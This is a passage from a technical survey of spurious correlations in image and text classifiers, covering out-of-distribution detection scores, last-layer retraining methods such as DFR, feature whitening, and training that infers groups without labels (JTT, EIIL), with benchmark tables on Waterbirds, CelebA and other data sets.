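The maximum softmax probability and the energy score use only the classifier's outputs. Feature-based scores use its internal representation instead. The Mahalanobis score, for example, fits a normal distribution to the features of each known class and measures the distance from an input to the nearest class mean, allowing for how much the features usually vary. The Gram score checks whether features occur together as they did in training. Ming and colleagues compared both with three output-based scores,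 including ODIN, which rescales the outputs and slightly perturbs the input. The table gives the FPR95, with 70% of birds on their usual background in Waterbirds:

| Score | Waterbirds: spurious | Waterbirds: non-spurious | CelebA: spurious | CelebA: non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
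| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

Feature-based scores detect non-spurious unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, but they help much less when the inputs share a familiar background. On CelebA, the energy score detects these spurious inputs better than either feature-based score.

The advantage of feature-based scores over output-based ones also depends on the implementation. Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers for the Mahalanobis score, which requires some unfamiliar inputs for tuning. Zhang and Ranganath used only the last layer before the output. The performance of their feature-based scores varied less with the strength of the correlation, but was sometimes worse than that of output-based scores even when the correlation was strong.

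More recent results on Waterbirds are much better. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 11 existing scores with their own method, SPROD, using features from a pretrained ResNet-50. SPROD represents each class by several average feature vectors, or prototypes:

1. Average the features of each class and assign every training example to the nearest average.
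2. Within each class, compute separate averages for the correctly and incorrectly assigned examples. The incorrect ones probably share a background with the other class.
3. Move each example to the nearest average within its class, and recompute the averages.

The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest prototype, with a smaller distance meaning a more familiar input. The method does not require attribute labels. The table gives the AUROC for spurious inputs:

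| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbors | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% |

The simple nearest-neighbor score, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, is almost as good as SPROD on Waterbirds, with an FPR95 of 4.8% compared with 4.7%. Bald men in CelebA are hard for every method to detect. The distance-based scores in the table are better than maximum softmax on the first three benchmarks, which have two classes each, but this advantage mostly disappears on the last two, which have 24 and 100 classes.

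With two classes, softmax can fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from known ones. Suppose the prototypes are at −1 and 1 on a line, and softmax turns the negative distances into probabilities. A known example at 0.5 gets a probability of 73% for the nearer class, while an unfamiliar input at 5 gets 88%, although it is far from both prototypes. The distance to the nearer prototype does separate them, since it is 0.5 for the known example and 4 for the unfamiliar input. When Zohrabi and colleagues applied softmax to SPROD's distances, detection became much worse on the two-class benchmarks.

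They also found that fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. This may partly explain why their results are so much better than the 2021 results. A network with general training can presumably recognize that a scene contains no bird, and fine-tuning on pictures that all contain birds does nothing to preserve that ability.

### An input with no evidence for either class

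Ming and colleagues also prove a theorem about spurious inputs in the Gaussian model of the previous section, for a classifier that uses the shortcut direction p. If β is the value of p·μ_e/σ_e² that all training environments share, the classifier's log-odds for y = 1 are

(2/σ_c²) μ_c·z_inv + 2β(p·z_e) + log(η/(1 − η))

The theorem assumes that the features of the unfamiliar object are perpendicular to μ_c, so the first term is zero and only the background and the label frequencies remain. For any confidence c between 0 and 1, the classifier gives label 1 exactly that probability when

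p·z_e = (1/2β) · log(c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c)))

In the earlier example with two environmental features, β was 0.894 and both labels were equally common. A confidence of 99% then requires p·z_e to be log(99)/1.789, or about 2.57. Among ordinary examples with label 1, p·z_e is normal with mean 0.894 and variance 1, so it exceeds 2.57 in about 5% of them. A background that produces 99% confidence is uncommon but well within the range of the training data.

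The theorem holds whenever β is not zero, because p·z_e can take any value, but it does not establish how often high-confidence backgrounds occur. It applies to a linear classifier constructed to use p and does not prove that a trained network would learn this direction. A confidence of 99% also does not guarantee that an input passes the detector, because the threshold depends on how confident the classifier is on known inputs.

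The assumption about the unfamiliar object also matters a great deal. The following FPR95 values are for the same example, with confidence as the score and unfamiliar objects on the training backgrounds:

| Invariant feature of unfamiliar objects | Optimal invariant predictor | Predictor using p |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% | 88% |
| Normal, mean 0 and variance 1 | 92% | 90% |

If the feature is always 0, as the theorem requires here, the optimal invariant predictor gives every unfamiliar object a probability of 50%, and the detector flags them all. If the feature varies as much as it does within a known class, ignoring the background does not help. The known classes in this example overlap so much that confidence hardly distinguishes their members from objects that fall between the classes. With known classes at 4 and −4 instead of 1 and −1, both rates in the second row would be below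 2%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn the features that would reveal an unknown one. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because dogs and cats had overlapping features. Removing the background would not be enough to correct this failure, because it comes from the features of the animal.

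### Training against the correlation

One might expect methods that reduce reliance on the background to improve detection. Ming and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using the energy score. The FPR95 for spurious inputs was:

| Training method | Waterbirds, 70% usual background | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| IRM | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Risk extrapolation | 73.8% | 72.4% |

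Two methods that aim to remove information about the environment from the features scored between 69.9% and 72.8%. Group DRO has the lowest rate on both benchmarks, but its advantage over ERM is at most 3.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

Ming and colleagues report only average accuracy for these networks, not worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds the average was 96.6% for both ERM and group DRO. It is therefore unclear whether better worst-group accuracy does not help detection or the training did not improve worst-group accuracy.

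Zhang and Ranganath give reasons to suspect that the training was at fault. Although Ming and colleagues describe the groups as pairs of label and background, the software they used requires every environment to contain all classes, so the groups had to be backgrounds alone. Group DRO can then change the share of pictures with water, but not the share of waterbirds among those pictures, so the background remains just as predictive. IRM has a similar problem, because if one environment has only water backgrounds and the other only land, a network can treat the two backgrounds differently without violating IRM's constraint.

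Their own remedy is to weight each training example by P(y)/P(y | a). If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 70% have their usual background, majority examples get a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and minority examples get 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. This weighting makes background and label independent. On Waterbirds, it raised the energy score's AUROC for spurious inputs from 82.1% to 86.9%. The gain is about twice its standard error, which is encouraging but not overwhelming evidence. When background labels were unavailable, using the outer border of each picture instead worked about as well.

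For feature-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty on how well the features and label together predict the background. They compute it on the weighted data because, on the original data, it would also discourage features of the bird, which predict the background too. The penalty generally improved detection, but not on their colored digits, and the CelebA results at 90% correlation varied too much to be clear. It also adds a lot of computation, because it requires updating a second model after every training step.

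### Stable features and artificial outliers

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and discards some of its features. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stylist, which uses the Wasserstein distance to compare each feature's distribution between training environments. For two distributions of the same shape, this is the distance between their means. Stylist removes the features with the largest average distance and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. The aim is to flag new objects while accepting known objects in new surroundings.

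In a test with objects pasted onto landscapes at a 95% correlation, keeping only the most stable 30% of features raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbor detector from 79.8% to 85.1%. With normalized features, the detector scored 86.2%, and removing features brought no gain. The largest improvement was on satellite images, where the AUROC rose from 41.9% to 49.9%, which is still no better than chance. The figures use whichever share of features gave the best result, so the gains are probably overstated.

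Stability has the same limitation here as in IRM. If one of the network's features were the direction p, it would have the same distribution in both training environments of the earlier example, and Stylist would rank it among the most stable features.

Two other methods train the network on artificial examples of what it should flag. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes background regions from the training pictures and trains the network to give them features with a small norm. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, create outliers that keep the style of the known data but have different core features. Both methods address the gap that Li, Lu and colleagues identify, because they train the network to distinguish a familiar background from a familiar object. How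 well they work presumably depends on how closely the artificial outliers resemble real ones.

### Does higher worst-group accuracy improve detection?

Worst-group accuracy and detection place different demands on a classifier. Suppose the invariant feature y and the environmental feature a are each 1 or −1, except that the invariant feature is 0 in an empty scene. If the classifier gives these features positive weights w₁ and w₂, its confidence, measured by the size of its score, is w₁ + w₂ for majority birds, w₁ − w₂ for minority birds (if w₁ is the larger weight) and w₂ for empty scenes.

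| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Worst-group accuracy | Majority confidence | Minority confidence | Empty-scene confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 100% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 100% | 5 | 1 | 2 |

A classifier classifies every group correctly if w₁ > w₂, but a threshold can separate empty scenes from all known birds only if w₁ > 2w₂. The second classifier is more confident about an empty lake than about a waterbird on land. If minority birds make up 10% of the known inputs, a detector that accepts 95% of known inputs must accept some minority birds, so it also accepts every empty scene.

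If minority birds make up only 5% of the known inputs, as in the Waterbirds training set, a threshold of 3 accepts all majority birds and rejects every empty scene, so the FPR95 falls to 0%. But it also rejects every minority bird. Like the coverage of prediction sets, the 95% target is an average over known inputs and doesn't guarantee anything for a particular group.

*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy does not establish that a network's internal features are invariant to an attribute such as the background. The final layer may ignore the background while the features still contain it. A feature-based score can then rate an unfamiliar object as familiar because its background is familiar.

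Studies of ordinary accuracy also give little reason to expect a simple relation between accuracy and detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models and found a rank correlation of 0.04 between the two. Detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports that leading detection methods gain some of their advantage by sacrificing accuracy on shifted data, and introduces a method intended to avoid this trade-off.

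The most direct evidence for a benefit is still Zhang and Ranganath's reweighting experiment, in which training that made classifiers more robust to a changed correlation also improved output-based detection. But robustness and detection did not always change together, since discarding majority examples instead of reweighting them gave similar output-based detection on Waterbirds but lower accuracy on balanced data.

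## Retraining only the last layer

Most image classifiers consist of many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and a last layer that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. If such a network fails on waterbirds on land, its features may contain too little information about the bird, or its last layer may give too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the problem is usually in the last layer. They claim that networks learn the invariant features well in ordinary training, even when the last layer gives those features little weight.

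### Deep feature reweighting

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from this claim:

1. Train a network on the full training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a small set with equally many examples of every group. In the main version, this set comes from the validation data and contains all of the smallest group and a random sample of each other group.
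4. Compute the frozen features of these examples and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from them. Repeat this with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

As with subsampling in the Gaussian model, the background does not help predict the label in balanced data, so the new last layer does not need to use it. Retraining works only if a weighted sum of the features can separate the bird from the background. If the network's only feature were x_inv + x_env, retraining the last layer could not separate the two.

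The balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has 4 × 133 = 532 images, while the usual network, ResNet-50, has 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an ℓ₁ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Its strength is the only setting they tune. The results were:

| Benchmark | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Average: ERM | Average: DFR |
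|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On the two image benchmarks, DFR is about as good as group DRO, with far fewer group labels. On MultiNLI it is 3 points worse.

### Testing whether the features are there

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for the invariant features more directly. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The worst-group accuracies were:

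| Training data | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a minority example misclassifies most of its worst group, but it recognizes birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. If the contributions of bird and background add up, reducing the weight on the background is the right correction.

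All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so they may already have learned to recognize birds. A second experiment gives better evidence because it used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck in its bottom half. The bottom picture always determined the label, and the top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples.

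At 100%, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, in line with what Shah and colleagues had found on similar data. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using balanced data. At 95% and 99%, it was almost as accurate as a network trained on the second picture alone. At 100%, it still worked well for digits and clothing but not for cars and trucks. This limits the claim, because a network may not learn an invariant feature that is much harder to learn than the environmental one if both features predict the same label in every training example.

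Retraining the last layer can also achieve much less than retraining the whole network. When the shape and texture of an object conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### Architecture, pretraining and regularization

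Later in 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare the features that different networks had learned. If two networks differ in worst-group accuracy before retraining but not after, the difference was in their last layers.

On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO had 90.6%. With the last layer retrained, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six benchmarks, no robust training method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after retraining, and retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks. So group DRO seems to succeed mostly by finding better weights for the same features that ERM learns.

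Regularization had a similarly small effect. Early stopping often raised worst-group accuracy before retraining but made little difference after it, and networks trained without weight penalties or data augmentation remained competitive. Overparameterization can therefore severely harm a classifier's last layer while leaving its features usable.

Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained between 40 and 78 networks on each of four image benchmarks and compared their average accuracy before retraining with their worst-group accuracy after it. The slope below is the rise in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, associated with each extra point of average accuracy.

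| Benchmark | Networks | Slope | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Satellite images | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The relation is almost perfectly linear on the first two benchmarks. A plausible reason is that every network can use the background or the person's gender, so differences in average accuracy mainly reflect how well each one recognizes the bird or the hair. On the X-rays, where the measure was worst-group AUC, the relation nearly disappears, and retraining often brings little improvement. A more accurate medical classifier therefore may not have better invariant features.

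The best network, ConvNeXt Large, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after retraining. It is newer and larger than ResNet-50, so these scores are weak evidence about the training method.

The Waterbirds result is also less impressive than it looks, because the features come mostly from pretraining. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2% with a refitted last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. For a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. That larger version includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as the main test of feature learning.

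Starting from random weights shows what a model can learn from the benchmark's own training data. After last-layer retraining, a ResNet-50 trained this way scored about 56% on Waterbirds, compared with 94% for one that started from ImageNet weights. On CelebA the figures were 86% and 88%. The original claim therefore holds on CelebA almost without help from pretraining, but on Waterbirds, which has only 4,795 training images, it depends mostly on ImageNet pretraining.

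### Skin lesions and colored patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the collection have a colored patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. To get a balanced set, Le and colleagues pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The accuracies were:

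| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one that was worst before retraining, so they report a rise from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the lowest group accuracy after retraining is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. By the usual definition, the gain is 13.3 points instead of 21.5.

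The errors in the ERM column do not look like those a spurious correlation typically causes. If the network treated a patch as strong evidence of a benign lesion, it should misclassify malignant lesions with a patch much more often than those without one, and it does not. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, which could explain most of the malignant errors.

After retraining, a patch makes the classifier more accurate for both classes. Perhaps the classifier can tell pasted patches from real ones. Every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted, so this difference would reveal the label, and the "balanced" set would contain a new spurious correlation.

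Le and colleagues also examined individual features with activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a feature responds to. Some features responded only to the lesion, and others only to patches or the edges of the image. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on average, which removed many of the patch and edge features. But it kept some features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

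A last layer could correct a mixed feature by using another feature to subtract the patch. A feature that switches is harder to correct, because it no longer carries information about the lesion when a patch is present. Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that results from one data set are not conclusive. Their results are a good reason to check every group after retraining, but weaker evidence that the invariant features are missing.

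### Why a new last layer helps

Researchers had reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tests two explanations for this improvement.

One possible explanation for why retraining helps starts from neural collapse, in which the training examples of each class end up with nearly identical features late in training. Majority examples would dominate the class averages, so the last layer would be biased toward the majority. Held-out examples do not collapse, and a new last layer fitted to them might approach a fairer max-margin classifier.

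The experiments do not support this. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The new last layer was still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin in the held-out set also did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

The other explanation is that the held-out set was better balanced. To test it, the researchers varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out sets, and kept the amount of data constant. They also trained the ERM networks on the held-out examples to make the comparison fair. Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. The retrained networks' worst-group accuracy was close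 to that of a whole network trained with the same balance.

This also accounts for some of the earlier reports. On Waterbirds, for instance, the held-out data had come from the balanced validation set.

MultiNLI was a partial exception, because accuracy there fell as the groups approached equal size. Equal groups are therefore not always the best choice.

These findings are compatible with the original claim, but they help explain the method by attributing the improvement to the balanced set. Retraining the last layer is a way to use that set with little compute. Why ordinary training learns the invariant features is still an open question. If different neurons learn the invariant and environmental features, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, a new last layer can reweight them.

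### How much weight a small class needs

Another option is to give minority examples more weight instead of discarding majority examples. This fails in overparameterized networks that fit every example, but it can work when retraining only the last layer, which has far fewer parameters and often cannot separate the retraining data perfectly.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight for this case. They consider two classes instead of four groups, with shares π₊ for the smaller and π₋ for the larger. The d features are normal with mean yμ and variance 1, and there are n retraining examples. With a squared loss, the errors of the two classes become equal when the smaller class has the weight

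ρ = (2π₋ − d/n) / (2π₊ − d/n)

This simplifies the paper's formula. With unlimited data, d/n is zero and the weight is the usual ratio π₋/π₊. With less data, the weight changes as if each class had lost d/2 examples, which is a larger share of the smaller class. If d/n is 2π₊ or more, no weight makes the errors equal.

Suppose the smaller class has a share of 20% and μ has length 2. The usual weight is 4, while the formula gives 7 for d/n = 0.2 and 25 for d/n = 0.35. The equations of Stromberg and colleagues then imply these errors:

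| Method | Smaller class, d/n = 0.2 | Larger class, d/n = 0.2 | Smaller class, d/n = 0.35 | Larger class, d/n = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 1.7% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| Usual weight | 5.6% | 4.1% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Equal-error weight | 5.5% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Discarding examples | 9.1% | 9.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Discarding examples is clearly worse than weighting them here, because it leaves too few examples to estimate the weights of d features. The advantage of the new weight over the usual one is much less clear. The new weight lowers the worse of the two errors by only about 0.1 points at d/n = 0.2, and raises that error at d/n = 0.35.

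Stromberg and colleagues prove that their weight is optimal if a larger weight always lowers the smaller class's error. This assumption fails in the last two columns because a very large weight makes the classifier depend on a few noisy examples.

Their experiments with real images are more favorable. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognize straight hair in CelebA and to tell airplanes from trucks in CIFAR-10. Most of the network's features carried little information, so they set d to the number of directions that account for 99% of the variance (3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10). With only 20 retraining examples, the new weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error than the usual one. With 1,000 examples from CelebA, neither weight was the best choice.

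This suggests that DFR may be wasteful in discarding most of the validation set, although the theory does not cover spurious correlations within a class. A shortage of retraining data does hurt in practice. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of cats and dogs with 81 validation images, on which DFR's worst-group accuracy is 72.8%. The paper's own method, which uses the validation images to adjust the features of training examples, reaches 77.2%.

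### Whitening the features

The scale of a feature also affects how much the last layer uses it. A feature with values of 5 and −5 needs a weight of 0.2 to give a margin of 1, which adds 0.04 to the squared norm of the weights. A feature with values of 1 and −1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. Max-margin classifiers and classifiers with an ℓ₂ penalty therefore rely more on features with a large variance.

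*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* removes this preference by whitening the features before fitting the last layer, which centers them, gives each a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between them. The max-margin classifier on whitened features has the smallest average squared margin among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Minimizing this average penalizes a shortcut that gives the majority very large margins, which fits Puli and colleagues' argument for equal margins.

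The theory uses the Gaussian model with noise features, where the environmental feature has a scale of γ. The invariant feature and the unscaled environmental feature both have variance σ². When there are more noise features than examples and both numbers grow, the weights on whitened data, converted back to the original features, approach

w_inv = (ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

w_env = ρσ² / (γ(ζ² − ρ²))

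where ζ = 1 + σ², and ρ is now the correlation between label and attribute, which is 0.8 for a 90% majority. Since w_env is divided by γ, a larger scale no longer gives the environmental feature more influence on the score.

How well this works depends on the noise. For σ² = 0.01, the invariant feature contributes 0.97 to the average score and the environmental feature contributes 0.02. For σ² = 1, the contributions are 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the advantage of scale, but if the invariant feature is noisy, the environmental feature still adds information and the classifier uses it.

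On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a last layer fitted to the training set by 13.5 points. Only scaling each feature to a variance of 1 gave lower accuracy than no preprocessing. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, negation words may not correspond to high-variance features, and a classifier may need those words to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

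These gains required neither group labels nor better group balance, because all versions used the same class weights. They support the view that the problem lies in the last layer's weights rather than in the features. They also qualify the finding that retraining works because of group balance, since changing the geometry of the features can help too.

Whitening improved DFR only on Waterbirds. The validation set in that experiment was as skewed as the training set and had just 13 waterbirds on land, so DFR had a balanced set of only 52 images. The benefit may be smaller with the usual validation set.

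### Large pretrained models

Models trained on far more data still have this problem, even if good features come largely from pretraining. Yazdan Parast and colleagues fitted an ordinary last layer to the frozen features of a large version of CLIP, using the Waterbirds training set. The resulting classifier had an average accuracy of 89.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 68.4%. Their method raised worst-group accuracy to 80.5% with the same frozen features, so at least part of the failure was again in the last layer.

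CLIP can also classify without a last layer of this kind. It compares a picture with written descriptions of the classes and chooses the closest, so the descriptions replace the weights. In this "zero-shot" use, CLIP is not trained on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background must come from pretraining or the wording of the descriptions. The low zero-shot scores that Roder and Schweighofer report for CLIP and Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds show that this reliance can be considerable.

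Using a larger model does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models from 16 families. When models differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2% lower. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. Across all 194 models, size had a correlation of 0.68 with overall performance and 0.05 with robustness to several attributes at once.

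This seems to conflict with the linear relation that Izmailov and colleagues found, but they measured worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer on balanced data. Without that refitting, a larger model may have better features and still weight them badly.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction to zero-shot models. The method uses a small balanced reference set to rescale the similarities between pictures and descriptions, without access to the model's parameters. It improves both worst-group and average accuracy on standard benchmarks.

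The evidence for language models is more encouraging, but there is less of it. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining was crucial for good results on MultiNLI, while the choice of pretraining text mattered less. In the whitening experiments, the newer DeBERTa-v3 had much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than BERT.

Pretraining may also change which attributes hurt worst-group accuracy. Pretrained features describe backgrounds, faces and many other things that a later task does not need. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that gender was easier to predict from the pretrained features of many networks than from their features after training on hair color. A zero-shot model skips training on the task and keeps whatever correlations its pretraining data contained. None of these studies traced a harmful attribute to the pretraining data, and someone who only downloads the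 model usually cannot do so.

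## Worst-group training without group labels

Group DRO needs the attribute of every training example, and few data sets record it. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a toxic comment classifier, for which someone would have to annotate each comment with every demographic identity it mentions. Whoever orders the annotation must also know in advance which attribute causes the failure. Retraining the last layer needs far fewer labels, but still some from every group.

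Many methods therefore try to infer the groups, usually starting from the mistakes of a biased model. If a classifier relies on the background, it mainly misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so a mistake is a sign that an example belongs to a minority group.

### Training twice

The simplest method of this kind, Just Train Twice (JTT), has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes.
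2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on all the data, repeating each example in the error set many times.

The first network's training has to stop early, because a large network eventually fits every training example, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes over the training data.

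Liu and colleagues then used the true group labels to examine the error set. Their figures imply this composition for Waterbirds:

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 72.9% | 1% |

The error set contains 87.5% of waterbirds on land, but more than half of the set is waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data. Removing these waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

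A rough calculation suggests why. The error set has about 257 images, including 49 waterbirds on land and 136 on water. If the second network trains on each of these images 50 times per pass, it receives about 2,460 waterbirds on land and 7,720 on water. If the waterbirds on water are left out of the error set, the number on water drops to 1,057, and a land background becomes evidence for a waterbird. The particular images matter much less than these proportions. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy was still 86%.

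Garg and colleagues calculate the minority share of the error set for an idealized case. Suppose the attribute agrees with the label in a share ρ of examples, and the first network predicts the attribute in all but a share ε of cases. The minority share is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this is 72%, well above the 46% in the table. At ε = 0.05 it falls to 50%. The majority is 19 times as large as the minority, so even a small error rate on the majority adds many majority examples.

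The error set also has to stay fixed long enough. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the second network's current mistakes every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they replaced it every 50.

Across four benchmarks, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues chose its settings using a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. ERM tuned with group labels does better, at 72.6% and 47.2%. A small number of labels can be enough, though, as JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labeled validation images.

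### Splitting the data to violate invariance

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* uses a biased model to create environments. Its method, EIIL, works as follows:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model violates the IRM constraint as strongly as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariant learner such as IRM, or with group DRO.

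In the second step, each example i has a probability q_i of belonging to the first environment. The first environment's loss weights the example by q_i, and the second's weights it by 1 − q_i. Gradient ascent then adjusts these probabilities to raise the IRMv1 penalty, which ordinary IRM training lowers. Finally, the algorithm assigns each example to the first environment with probability q_i and otherwise to the second.

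The four groups of Waterbirds show which split this favors. Suppose the reference model uses only the background, so its output has two values, water and land. Put the majority groups in environment 1 and the minority groups in environment 2. The probability that the bird is a waterbird is then:

| Output of reference model | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 0 | 1 |
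| Land | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so no other split can violate the constraint more. In the original Colored MNIST environments, the difference for color is only 0.1. A feature of the bird that determines the label satisfies the constraint in both environments, so an invariant learner can use that feature but not the background.

This maximum is not unique. Putting all waterbirds in one environment and all landbirds in the other also gives a difference of 1 in both rows. That split is useless, because every feature then violates the constraint. The IRMv1 penalty does tell the two splits apart. Let label y and attribute a be 1 or −1 and agree in 95% of cases for each label. With the loss ½(s − y)², the best score based on a alone is s = 0.9a. The derivative in the penalty is then, for a single example,

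s² − s·y = 0.81 − 0.9ay

which is −0.09 for majority examples and 1.71 for minority ones. A split by agreement keeps these values apart, so the two environments have derivatives of −0.09 and 1.71. A split by label mixes them 95 to 5 in each environment, and both derivatives are zero.

On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the environments provided. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, with group DRO as the last step, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% for ERM to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. EIIL did not use group labels in training, but its settings came from earlier work that tuned them with such labels.

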